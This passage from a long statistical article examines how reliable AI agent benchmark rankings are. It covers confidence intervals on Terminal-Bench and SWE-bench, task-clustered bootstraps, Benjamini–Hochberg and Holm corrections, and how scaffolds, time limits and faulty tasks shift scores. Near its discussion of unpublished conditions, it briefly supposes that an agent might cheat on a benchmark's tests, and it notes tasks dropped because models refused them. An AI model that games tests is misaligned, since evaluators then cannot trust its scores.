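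SWE-bench also maintains a leaderboard called Bash Only, which compares models in the same simple scaffold and sets the temperature to 0 for every model that allows it. Using one scaffold removes a large source of differences between entries. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, Devstral-2 scored 63.5% in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other. Setting the temperature to 0 removes much less variation, since scores in the same experiment still had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.8 points between runs at that temperature.

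## Terminal-Bench: intervals over attempts, intervals over tasks, and the ranking

Terminal-Bench reports uncertainty more fully than SWE-bench. Entrants attempt every task several times, and each leaderboard score has a margin of error. The benchmark tests agents on command-line tasks. Epoch AI describes a task as a folder with an instruction, a self-contained computing environment and a test script. Terminal-Bench (2025) announced version 2.0, which has 89 tasks, in November 2025 and noted that nearly every leading developer had used the first version.

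The leaderboard ranks combinations of model and scaffold. Harbor is the software that runs the benchmark, and its *Submit to a leaderboard* currently requires each entry to include at least five attempts at each task, with standard time limits and computing resources. Five attempts at each of 89 tasks make 445 attempts, the same number as in the invented example.

The tasks vary widely in difficulty. *Terminal Bench 2.0* (GitHub user simonw, 2026) tabulates 10,947 public attempts by 27 entries, 24 of which made 445 attempts each and three of which made 89 each. All 123 attempts to compile Doom for an unusual processor failed, while 121 of 123 attempts at git-leak-recovery succeeded. At least 78% of attempts failed on each of 15 tasks, and at least 91% succeeded on each of another 15. A different selection of 89 tasks could therefore move every score by several points.

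The gap between two places in the same table can be very small. The second entry had 332 successes and the third had 333, but the second has the higher average, apparently because the calculation leaves out a few attempts that ended without a recorded result.

### What the published margin covers

Neither the leaderboard nor the submission rules define the margin. Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the benchmark, calls the margins for version 2.0 95% confidence intervals, but doesn't specify whether they are computed over attempts or over tasks. The published numbers narrow down the possibilities.

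The clearest evidence comes from version 2.1, a revision with the same number of tasks. In September 2026 Harbor listed 22 entries for it, the lowest scoring 58.6% ± 2.4. If that entry's 445 attempts were independent, its margin would be ±4.6. An interval clustered by task would be at least as wide, unless every task were equally hard for the agent. So ±2.4 is almost certainly not either kind of interval.

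A margin of ±2.4 is consistent with attempt noise alone, since it would imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.72, which is normal for agents. Two entries in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* provide another clue. Both scored 65.8%, but one has a margin of 2.7 points and the other 3.3. The pooled formula would give them the same margin if they made the same number of attempts.

Outside sources describe the intervals the same way. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, the margin in that later version reflects run-to-run variance. Vrdoljak and colleagues included a run-to-run interval in their own results so that readers could compare them with Terminal-Bench's.

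| Margin for the entry at 58.6% | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|
| Published | ±2.4 |
| All 445 attempts treated as independent | ±4.6 |
| Clustered by task, if the published margin is attempt noise | ±9.0 |

The exact formula is unknown, but there is no evidence of a mistake here. A margin of about 2.4 points is right for benchmark accuracy, but the margin for generalized accuracy should be nearly four times as wide.

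Without a definition of the margins, readers can misinterpret them. In July 2026 Terminal-Bench listed 17 of the same entries with margins about half as large as in September, including ±1.2 for the lowest. The ratio is close to two in every row, so the July list probably gave one standard error and the September list a 95% margin. A reader who took ±1.2 for a 95% interval would have underestimated even the attempt noise.

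Even with the September margins of error, combined as for any two independent scores, only 2 of the 21 neighbouring pairs in the ranking are distinguishable on these 89 tasks. The top five entries, which scored between 85.8% and 87.4%, are indistinguishable from one another.

### The ranking recomputed over tasks

In August 2026 the author of an online forum post re-analysed the public data for Terminal-Bench 2.0 to see which differences would hold for similar tasks. The data covered 52,104 attempts, and the author chose the method before looking at the results:

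1. Calculate each agent's success rate on every task and average these rates with equal weight. The number of attempts varied widely between tasks, so a plain average over attempts would have given some tasks far more influence than others.
2. Estimate the uncertainty of the scores with a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks.
3. Use the same kind of resampling to test the difference between every two agents. With 26 agents there are 26 × 25 / 2 = 325 pairs.
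4. Correct the results for the number of comparisons.

Other evaluators use this bootstrap too. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, adopted it after a pilot with an intraclass correlation of 0.48.

Of the 25 neighbouring pairs in the Terminal-Bench ranking, 24 did not differ significantly. The entries ranked 5 to 13 all scored between 62% and 67%. Of all 325 pairs, about 75 (23%) did not differ significantly. Treating attempts as independent would have made the intervals half as wide.

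The clustering formula predicts that factor of two for five attempts per task and the author's intraclass correlations of 0.5 to 0.8. The factor is less consistent with the size of the dataset. If the 52,104 attempts were spread evenly over 26 agents and 89 tasks, each agent would have about 22 attempts per task, and pooling them would make the intervals nearly four times too narrow. A few heavily repeated entries may account for much of the data.

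The result for neighbours is less damning than it sounds, because any crowded leaderboard will contain many neighbours that a test cannot separate. In simonw's table, 27 entries cover a range of about 50 points, so the average gap between neighbours is less than two points. Adding more entrants creates more of these inseparable neighbours, even if the benchmark stays equally precise.

The author found no significant difference in about 72 of the 325 pairs of agents. There would be exactly 72 such pairs if each agent differed significantly from all the others except those within three places of it. A published rank was therefore typically accurate to within about three places, though less so for ranks 5 to 13, where scores were close together.

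*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) reports the same pattern for 39 models playing games. After grouping related games, the analysis separated 693 of the 741 pairs of models, but only 11 of the 38 pairs that were neighbours in the ranking.

### Correcting for 325 comparisons

A test at the 5% level wrongly finds a difference between two equal agents 5% of the time. If all 26 agents were equally good, testing all 325 pairs would still produce about 16 significant differences on average. Anyone who searches a leaderboard for significant leads therefore needs a stricter standard than someone who compares two agents chosen in advance.

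The forum author used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among all the differences declared significant. It starts from each test's p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two agents were equally good. With the p-values in order from smallest to largest, the limit for the k-th is

**limit for the k-th p-value = 0.05 × k / 325**

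The method finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then declares that difference and all those with smaller p-values significant. Here about 250 pairs passed, so the effective limit was about 0.05 × 250 / 325, or 0.038. This is hardly stricter than an uncorrected test, since a lead has to exceed 2.07 standard errors instead of 1.96, so the correction cannot explain why so many pairs were unresolved. It also allows some false positives, on average up to about a dozen among the 250 differences.

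A stricter alternative, the Holm method, limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) applied it to all 45 pairs among the top ten of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found no significant differences.

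That result is partly due to the strictness of the method. With 45 pairs, the largest lead must exceed about 3.3 standard errors to pass. In the invented example, this would raise the threshold from the paired margin of 5.3 points for a single comparison to almost 9 points. A buyer could use the lower threshold only if they had chosen which two agents to compare before seeing the leaderboard, not if they picked first and second place from it.

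The same analysis also found no significant difference between any two of the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified. The top ten now span 3.6 points, whereas in September 2024 they spanned 19.2 points and formed three distinguishable tiers. A benchmark can thus stop distinguishing the leading agents well before they have solved all its tasks.

### From pairwise tests to a range of ranks

Hundreds of pairwise results are hard to read, but they convert easily into a range of possible ranks for each agent. An agent's best possible rank is one plus the number of agents significantly better than it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of agents minus the number significantly worse than it.

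Suppose five agents have the scores below and, to keep things simple, a difference is significant if it is at least 6 points.

| Agent | Score | Significantly better agents | Significantly worse agents | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74% | none | C, D, E | 1–2 |
| B | 70% | none | D, E | 1–3 |
| C | 66% | A | E | 2–4 |
| D | 62% | A, B | E | 3–4 |
| E | 50% | A, B, C, D | none | 5 |

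A is significantly better than C, but B can't be distinguished from either. Leaderboards therefore often have no clear boundaries between tiers, and overlapping ranges describe them better than groups do.

Applying the Holm method to all pairs gives at least a 95% chance that all the ranges are correct at once. Ranges based on the Benjamini–Hochberg method have no such guarantee, because that method allows some false differences, and each one makes a range too short.

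Another approach is to rank the agents in each bootstrap sample. *UnityBench-Mini3D* (2026), a benchmark of 77 game-development tasks, did this 100,000 times. The agent with the highest score came first in only 32% of the samples, but it was in the top three in 79%. The benchmark can identify a leading group with some confidence, but not the best agent in it.

Terminal-Bench supports broad distinctions of this kind. On the September list for version 2.1, GPT-6 Astra led with 87.4%, almost 29 points ahead of GLM-5.1 in last place. A lead of about 20 points would be enough to claim that Astra is better at similar tasks, even without pairing and with the strictest correction for all 231 pairwise comparisons. Its 0.4-point lead over second place is not significant by any of these methods.

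Agents with widely separated scores also kept their order after the repair of 28 faulty tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports a rank correlation of 0.958 between versions 2.0 and 2.1 for 19 agents, where 1 would mean an identical order. In Snorkel AI's comparison of 14 representative agents, however, the top two changed places. GPT-5.4 led GPT-5.3-Codex by 2.7 points before the repairs and trailed it by 1.8 afterwards. Since 61 tasks stayed the same, neither comparison shows how well the ranking would hold on a new set of tasks.

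### A difference that is not significant is not a tie

The forum author calls the unresolved 23% of pairs statistically equivalent, but the tests don't show that. The data for those pairs may also be compatible with a large difference, as they are for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on ExpertCrowd-SWE.

To show that two agents are equivalent, an evaluator first has to choose the largest difference that would be unimportant, say 3 points. The usual test then requires the entire 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie between −3 and +3. In the invented example with 89 tasks, the interval extends about 4.5 points to either side of the observed difference, even though the two agents' task scores have a correlation of 0.8, so two agents with exactly the same score would fail the test. They would need about 200 tasks to pass, and more if their scores differed at all.

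*Mid-Harness* (2026) tests an addition to a terminal agent with six models, each making three attempts at 98 tasks. The paired intervals for the improvement were above zero for two models and included zero for the other four. The paper correctly concludes that the analysis does not resolve a difference for those four, which leaves open whether the addition helped them.

An unresolved lead is still some evidence that the leader is better. If the standard error of a lead is 2.7 points and nothing else is known about the agents, a two-point lead makes it about 77% likely that the leader is really better, and a 0.4-point lead makes it 56% likely. Someone choosing between two equally expensive agents should still pick the one with the higher score, but a small difference in price or speed would be a good reason to choose the other.

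The re-analysis is also one author's forum post, and its scores differ slightly from the official ones because the leaderboard averages attempts differently. The author doesn't specify whether each test compared both agents on the same redrawn tasks. If not, the tests were less sensitive than paired tests and left too many pairs of agents statistically indistinguishable. The main finding is still credible because the separate analysis of the top ten also found no significant differences among them.

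### Newer versions of the leaderboard

Terminal-Bench's developers introduced version 3.0, with 74 harder tasks, in July 2026, citing the narrow range of scores on the old leaderboard as one reason. The new tasks did separate some agents. In the same scaffold, Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 points on version 3.0. At an intraclass correlation of 0.65, the larger lead is just statistically significant when generalized to similar tasks, even without pairing the two models' scores by task. The smaller lead would be significant only if those scores had a correlation of at least about 0.75.

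The announcement gave the new scores without margins of error. GPT-5.6 Sol was first with 34.4% and Claude Fable 5 second with 33.8%, a gap of about two successes in 370 attempts. The developers sensibly described the two as similar.

Version 4.0 followed in August with 66 tasks. Terminal-Bench removed eight, two of them because all the latest models solved them in all five attempts. Removing such tasks makes the gaps between agents look larger but barely affects their statistical significance. A task that two agents always solve contributes nothing to the difference between them, so dropping it increases the average lead and its standard error by almost the same factor.

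In Snorkel AI's October list of Terminal-Bench 4.0 results, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 64.8% ± 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 second with 61.8% ± 2.9. The three-point lead is smaller than the combined margin of 4.2 points from variation between attempts, so even a rerun on the same 66 tasks could reverse the order. As an estimate of performance on similar tasks, Opus 5.5's score alone would have a margin of nearly 10 points.

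Opus 5.5's 6.6-point lead over GPT-6 Astra, which is third with 58.2%, is better supported. The lead exceeds the attempt noise, so Opus 5.5 is probably better on these 66 tasks. That conclusion would extend to similar tasks only if the two models' task scores had a correlation of about 0.8, roughly twice their correlation on ExpertCrowd-SWE.

First place also depends on who runs the test. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, an independent set of results on the same tasks, ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%. Snorkel AI's later list ranks it third with 60.9%. If both scores have attempt noise of about 3 points, the 6.3-point gap is too large for chance alone and probably comes from a difference in scaffold or settings.

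## Hardware, scaffolds and faulty tasks: errors that no sampling interval covers

Kimi K3.1 Pro's two scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 probably differ because two evaluators ran the model under different conditions. A confidence interval doesn't cover that difference, because it only describes variation between repetitions of the same procedure. Repeating the test averages out sampling error, but it doesn't remove the effect of the test conditions, which shift the score in the same direction every time.

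Suppose a time limit keeps the agent in the 89-task example from finishing four tasks that it would otherwise always solve. Its score is then 4.5 points lower in every run, and further attempts only narrow the interval around the lower value. The typical total error combines the two parts:

**typical total error = √(standard error² + shift²)**

With five attempts at each task, random variation between attempts has a standard error of 1.4 points, and the total standard error is 4.7 points. Unlimited attempts would only reduce the total to 4.5 points.

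Whether the shift counts as an error depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. A company that needs results within 15 minutes should test agents with that limit, but the limit misleads someone who wants to know what an agent can do with enough time. It distorts a comparison between two agents only if it lowers one agent's score more than the other's.

### Time limits, memory and crashes

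Buchanan and colleagues note that a 2026 study by Anthropic showed that the configuration of the computing infrastructure alone can shift coding agents' scores. To measure the effect of one setting, the time limit, they ran GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in both OpenAI's Codex scaffold and Terminus-2, the benchmark's baseline scaffold. Under the standard time limits, the model scored about 20 points higher in Codex. With limits up to 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

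A 20-point lead on 89 tasks is statistically significant by any of the usual tests. A reader would be right to conclude from those tests that GPT-5.4 does better in Codex under the standard limits, but couldn't tell from them that the reason is mostly speed.

Time limits matter this much because agents often run into them. More than half of the failed attempts on version 2.1 ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI to 68% in Anthropic's Claude Code, but different models ran in each scaffold, so these figures don't rank the scaffolds by speed. The tests still run on whatever the agent has left behind after a timeout, and about 12% of timed-out attempts passed.

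The memory and processing power available to agents also vary between published scores. Anthropic reported a Terminal-Bench 2.0 score for Claude Opus 4.6 from a setup that guaranteed each task its standard resources and let the task use up to three times that amount. The public leaderboard requires standard resources, so its scores are not strictly comparable with Anthropic's.

Evaluators also have to decide how to treat attempts that break for technical reasons, such as a crashed container or an interrupted connection to the model. Buchanan and colleagues dropped these attempts, roughly 27% of the total, from their analysis of failures. If 27% of an agent's attempts broke and an evaluator counted them as failures, an agent that succeeds in 60% of its valid attempts would score only 44%. Dropping broken attempts is fair if they occur at random, but it inflates the agent's score if the agent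 caused the crash, for example by using too much memory. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of agents that speed up programs, sensibly excludes runs that an outside failure interrupted and keeps those in which the agent ran out of memory.

The company that hosts a model can also affect its score. In Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, the same open models scored differently on 198 science questions depending on the provider. Some providers cut answers short or refused requests because of rate limits. One never received the setting for reasoning effort, so a model performed the same at all three levels. Epoch AI counted persistent connection errors as failures in this experiment, which is reasonable for comparing providers, but it normally removes such errors before it publishes a model's score.

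### What repairing the tasks changed

Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, even though the benchmark had gone through human review, automated checks and a search for exploits before its release. In 16 tasks the instructions did not match the tests, 12 had broken because outside software or web content changed, and 8 had environment problems, such as too little memory. Some tasks had more than one fault.

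Version 2.1 repaired all 28. These are some of the largest changes in success rate, averaged over agents:

| Task | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| polyglot-rust-c | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15.0% | 66.7% |
| sam-cell-seg | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| overfull-hbox | 53.3% | 36.7% |

On the first five tasks, the tests had often rejected valid solutions. Repairing these tasks raised the average score by about 3.4 points, out of 4.2 points for all 28 repairs. Repairing the last task lowered the score, because a broken environment had let its tests accept wrong answers.

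The repairs affected agents unevenly. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 announcement reports a largest gain of 12.1 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, while the two weakest agents in Buchanan and colleagues' comparison scored slightly lower. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so making them solvable did little to help agents that rarely solve hard tasks. No agent moved more than three places in the ranking.

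A gain of 12 points is larger than even a task-clustered margin for 89 tasks, which is about 8 or 9 points. No one could have detected the faulty tasks from the interval. If a test rejects every correct solution, the agent fails all five attempts, just as it would on a task that is too hard for it. Because the outcome never varies, the faulty task narrows the interval for attempt noise. The task-clustered interval covers other samples of tasks, but only those with a similar share of faults.

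The Chinese developer Z.ai had already released its own corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and reported that changes to the environments alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Where instructions and tests disagreed, Z.ai rewrote the instructions to match the tests. Version 2.1 more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, which avoids giving the agent part of the answer in the instructions. Scores on the two versions are therefore not interchangeable.

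Faults are common elsewhere too. Buchanan and colleagues' audit tool flagged 14 of 34 tasks picked at random from a collection drawn from 29 benchmarks, and human reviewers confirmed 12 of them as faulty. The reviewers also found faults the tool had missed. The collection was still in development, so the rate in finished benchmarks may be lower.

Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench fixed 19 tasks and removed 8: two that every leading model solved, two that models refused to do, two with public solutions, and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems. It also set an eight-hour time limit for every task. To choose the resources, the developers followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with far more than they need, then picking a setting that does not affect the scores.

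Several models have scores in the same scaffold on both versions, from the Terminal-Bench announcement of version 3.0 and from Snorkel AI's list for version 4.0:

| Model | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 33.8% | 44.5% ± 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | 37.3% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.1% | 23.6% ± 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20.8% | 21.5% ± 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14.6% | 12.4% ± 3.1 |

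Removing tasks cannot fully account for Fable 5's rise. A score of 33.8% on 74 tasks means it solved 25. Even if Fable 5 had failed all eight removed tasks, its score on the remaining 66 would have risen to only 37.9%. The other 6.6 points must come from the repairs, the longer time limit, random variation between attempts or a different effort setting. The announcement of version 3.0 doesn't give the effort setting.

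GPT-5.6 Sol led Fable 5 by only 0.6 points on version 3.0, but Fable 5 leads by 7.2 points on version 4.0. If the older scores had similar margins of error, random variation between attempts would alone give this 7.8-point change a margin of error of about 7.6 points. The new conditions probably favoured Fable 5, but the change barely exceeds that margin. Sonnet 5 may still be at a disadvantage, because it sometimes hit its output limit and the developers had not enabled the higher one.

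Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions to show which scores remain valid. When the first digit changes, evaluators have to rerun the agents. When the second changes, they only have to regrade the old attempts, and when the third changes, the old results still stand.

### How much the scaffold matters

The forum author who re-analysed the Terminal-Bench 2.0 data also compared entries that use the same model in different scaffolds:

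| Model | Scaffolds | Highest minus lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 15 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 8 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 3 | 6 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 4 points |

Scores would vary somewhat even if scaffolds made no difference. Attempt noise on this leaderboard typically gives a standard error of about 1.2 points, so four equally good entries would span 2.5 points on average and more than 4.4 points only 5% of the time. Chance could therefore explain the 4-point spread for Gemini 3 Pro, but not the 15-point spread for Claude Opus 4.5.

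The scaffold may not account for all 15 points, because different teams submitted the entries at different times and may have chosen different settings or put more work into tuning for one model. In a controlled experiment, one evaluator would run each model in each scaffold with everything else held constant. The author concludes that choosing a scaffold matters more than choosing between top models, but this unevenly compares the full range across scaffolds with the gap between adjacent models in a ranking where scores are close. The author could not compare several models in one scaffold.

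*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that scores on the SWE-bench leaderboard had a median range of 15.6 points for one model across scaffolds and 12.0 points for one scaffold across models. Five pairs of model and scaffold appeared more than once, and even these repeat submissions had a median range of 5.4 points. The paper rightly treats these figures as associations, because teams tune models and scaffolds together.

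*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) statistically separates the effects of the model and the scaffold. It attributes 81% of the variance in coding agents' ability to the model, 14% to the scaffold and 5% to the particular pairing. With only ten models and ten scaffolds, the intervals are wide, at 54% to 93% for the model and 2% to 39% for the scaffold. The pairing can still matter in single cases. In one company's scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had its best result, 53%, and GPT-4o had one of its worst, 26%, though GPT-4o reached 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds.

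Controlled tests tend to find smaller effects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on the same 642 tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. Because the variance of a single pass-or-fail outcome is at most 0.25, these shares correspond to standard deviations of up to 2.7 percentage points between scaffolds and 8.2 between models. Scaffold differences of that size are enough to reorder close neighbours on a leaderboard. The scaffold had a clearer effect on token use, since Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

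A comparison that holds everything else constant is still unreliable if the sample is tiny. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks, with one attempt each. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 27 percentage points, or four tasks, while noise between attempts was about two tasks. The paper therefore presents the result as an estimate rather than a test.

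The large and small effects are compatible. Scores may differ little among three general-purpose scaffolds with ample limits, while a slow scaffold under a tight time limit can lower a score by 20 points, as it did for GPT-5.4.

### The agent as a configurable system

An agent's results also depend on what users tell it and how long they let it work. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) measured these effects in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* by giving a coding agent four scientific tasks, such as using images to estimate how far away galaxies are. For each task, the agent could find and run a published specialist model.

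The main experiment varied five parts of the agent's configuration: how much information it received, whether it reasoned in writing, how firmly the prompt asked it to check its work, the time limit (5, 10 or 20 minutes) and the size of the underlying model. Testing every combination required 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 configurations per task. Each configuration was run five times on each task, for a total of 8,640 runs.

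In 42% of configuration-task pairs, the agent submitted an answer in some of the five runs and ran out of time in others. This share ranged from 18% to 72% across tasks. It partly reflects the short time limits, so it shouldn't be read as a failure rate for agents in general.

On the three tasks where the specialist model was better than the agent's own model, differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts, meaning those that clearly beat a trivial answer. Over all completed runs, the share was 39.4%. The rest came from repeating the same configuration. This share is also an intraclass correlation, but it compares configurations on one task, whereas the figures for benchmarks compare tasks for one agent. If ρ is the share for a single run, the share for an average of n runs is

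**nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

For five runs and ρ = 0.461, this gives 0.81, just above the conventional threshold of 0.8. Wiedmann and colleagues therefore recommend about five runs per configuration. Reaching the threshold takes seven runs if weak attempts are also counted. Even with five or seven runs, an evaluator may still be unable to distinguish two similar configurations.

The 46% depends on which configurations the researchers chose, and it would have been smaller if they had left out the highest level of information, which gave the agent a complete recipe for the task. On the galaxy task, every completed run with the recipe matched the specialist model. Without any extra information, the agent made no genuine attempt in about nine in ten completed runs.

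More generally, the effects of these settings depend on the model. Information had the largest effect on every task for the three sizes of Qwen model in the main experiment, while time had the largest effect for Claude Sonnet 5. An evaluator who picks a single time limit therefore also influences which model looks better, and repeating the test under that limit would not reveal this influence.

### Benchmarks that measure speed

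Hardware matters most when the score is a running time. Three benchmarks, GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, test how well agents make real programs faster by comparing their results with reference solutions written by human programmers. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026), Chen, Sun and colleagues found that the reference solutions' results often don't reproduce on other machines. They ran all 740 reference solutions three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, and checked whether the program was faster than the original and whether the task still met the benchmark's admission rule.

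| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster in all 12 runs | Met the benchmark's rule in all 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |

Passing all 12 runs is a strict standard, since a task with a 90% chance of passing each run independently would pass all 12 only 28% of the time. But strictness doesn't explain the result for SWE-Perf, whose median reference solution changed the running time by just 0.03%. When the reference is hardly faster than the original program, small timing differences decide whether the task shows any improvement. SWE-Perf's timings were steadier than those of the other two benchmarks, but the median solution in those benchmarks cut the running time by more than half.

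The scoring rule also affects the results. Eight agents appear on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards, which rank 9 of the 28 pairs of agents in opposite order. Five of those nine pairs include GPT-5, which ranks seventh of the eight on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency.

GSO counts the tasks on which an agent at least matches the reference solution. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup by the reference speedup on each task, sets any ratio below 0.001 to 0.001, and takes the harmonic mean:

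**score = N / Σ(1 / ratioᵢ)**

An agent that matches the reference on all 498 tasks scores 1. If it matches 497 and has the minimum ratio on one, the sum rises from 498 to 1,497 and the score drops to 0.33. For each of the eight agents, its worst ten tasks accounted for 59% to 83% of its sum. This scoring method may suit a user who cannot tolerate a single severe slowdown, but it makes the ranking depend on very few tasks.

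When Chen and colleagues applied GSO's rule to both sets of results, the disagreements fell from nine to six. The remaining six come from differences in the tasks or from chance. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for example, rank in opposite order on the two leaderboards but differ by only one task on GSO.

### Reading a score whose conditions are unpublished

Some evaluators publish enough detail for readers to judge these effects. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that at most four agents ran at a time on each server for Terminal-Bench, and it lists the processor, the memory and the faster service tier the researchers paid for, because the benchmark limits time. The researchers did not measure how much the service tier changed the scores, but readers know to look for it when comparing these scores with others.

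*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues against comparing agents without reporting the scaffold. Its examples include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another on Princeton's leaderboard for a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. If one company reports a score in its own scaffold and another uses a poorly matched one, readers may learn little about the models by comparing the scores.

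A reader who has only the scores can make a rough allowance for unknown conditions. Suppose these conditions shift each score independently, with a standard deviation of 3 points, close to the upper figure for scaffolds in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. The difference between two scores then has a margin of 1.96 × √(3² + 3²), or 8.3 points, from this source alone. In the invented example, the first agent led by seven points, with a paired margin of 5.3 points. Adding the allowance raises the margin to √(5.3² + 8.3²), or about 10 points, so the lead is no longer significant. The assumed 3 points may be too low, since the median range between repeat submissions on SWE-bench is 5.4 points.

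Two agents are usually better compared using one evaluator's results, on the same version of the benchmark and with the same limits. The effects of the shared conditions then cancel at least in part, and the paired margin applies to which agent does better in that setup. If no such results exist, a high score still shows that the model can reach that level in at least one setup, provided the tests are sound and the agent didn't cheat. A low score is much weaker evidence of what the model cannot do, because the cause may be a short time limit, an unsuitable scaffold or a faulty test.

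## The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index: ranking models by a weighted average

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs every model itself with consistent settings, which avoids many of the mismatches between scores from different developers. It ranks models by its Intelligence Index, a single number from 0 to 100 that averages a model's results on several evaluations. In version 5.0.1, from November 2026, Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations in four categories, each worth a quarter of the total:

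| Category | Evaluation | What it tests | Weight | Tasks | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Long business projects | 15% | 91, in 4 scenarios | 1 |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 5% | 657 | 1 |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions on long documents | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source programs | 15% | 132 | 3 |
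| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 10% | 66 | 3 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Research workflows | 15% | 70 | 3 |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% | 40 | 5 |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual knowledge and wrong guesses | 15% | 3,000 | 1 |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Difficult academic questions | 10% | 1,000 | 1 |

Raschka's online gallery comparing language models lists category scores for Mistral Large 4 of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions. Their average is 26.05, and the official index is 26.0.

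The two general evaluations contain 4,000 of the index's 5,156 tasks but have a quarter of the weight. The two Terminal-Bench evaluations have the same combined weight with only 136 tasks. The index is therefore much less precise than its total number of tasks suggests.

### The standard error of a weighted average

Let wₖ be the weight of evaluation k and SEₖ the standard error of the model's score on it. If the errors are independent,

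**standard error of the index = √[ Σ wₖ² × SEₖ² ]**

Independence is a reasonable starting point for sampling error. An unusually easy selection of physics problems doesn't make the coding tasks any easier.

Artificial Analysis doesn't publish the intraclass correlation for each evaluation, so suppose it is 0.6, every task is pass or fail, and a model scores 50% on every part of the index. The between-task variance B is then 0.15 and the within-task variance W is 0.10. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks with three attempts at each, so the variance of its score is (0.15 + 0.10/3)/70, which gives a standard error of 5.1 points. Its weight in the index is 15%, so it contributes a standard error of 0.77 index points, which gives a 95% margin of error of 1.5 points.

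The same calculation for the other parts, leaving out AA-Briefcase because its score is a rating and not a percentage, gives these results:

| Evaluation | Margin of its own score | Margin it adds to the index | Share of the index's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | ±10.0 | ±1.5 | 35% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | ±12.8 | ±1.3 | 25% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | ±7.3 | ±1.1 | 18% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | ±10.3 | ±1.0 | 16% |
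| The other four together | | ±0.6 | 5% |
| All eight | | ±2.6 | 100% |

Four evaluations, with 308 tasks in total, account for about 95% of the variance. Doubling the 3,000 questions in AA-Omniscience would hardly change the margin of error, and unlimited attempts at every task would reduce it only from 2.6 to 2.3 points.

The result isn't very sensitive to the assumed correlation. Values from 0.5 to 0.75 give margins from 2.4 to 2.7 points. Scores further from 50% are less variable, so a model that scores 75% or 25% on every part has a margin of 2.2 points. FrontierCode and AutomationBench-AA give partial credit, which probably lowers the margin somewhat further.

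A fault that affects several parts of the index at once would add up instead of averaging out. Artificial Analysis runs both Terminal-Bench evaluations in the same scaffold. If that scaffold lowered a model's score by four points on each, the model's index score would drop by one point in every run.

### An interval from repeated runs would be narrower

Artificial Analysis' methodology describes 95% intervals for some of its ratings from pairwise comparisons. In an online forum discussion of version 4.2, users cited an interval for the index as a whole, which the company had estimated by running certain models more than ten times.

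An interval based on reruns covers only the variation between attempts at the same tasks. Under the assumptions above, the margin for version 5.0.1 of the index is then about 1 point, compared with 2.6 points when the claim extends to similar tasks. People are encouraged to make the broader claim by the name "Intelligence Index".

For the lead of one model over another, the same assumptions give these thresholds:

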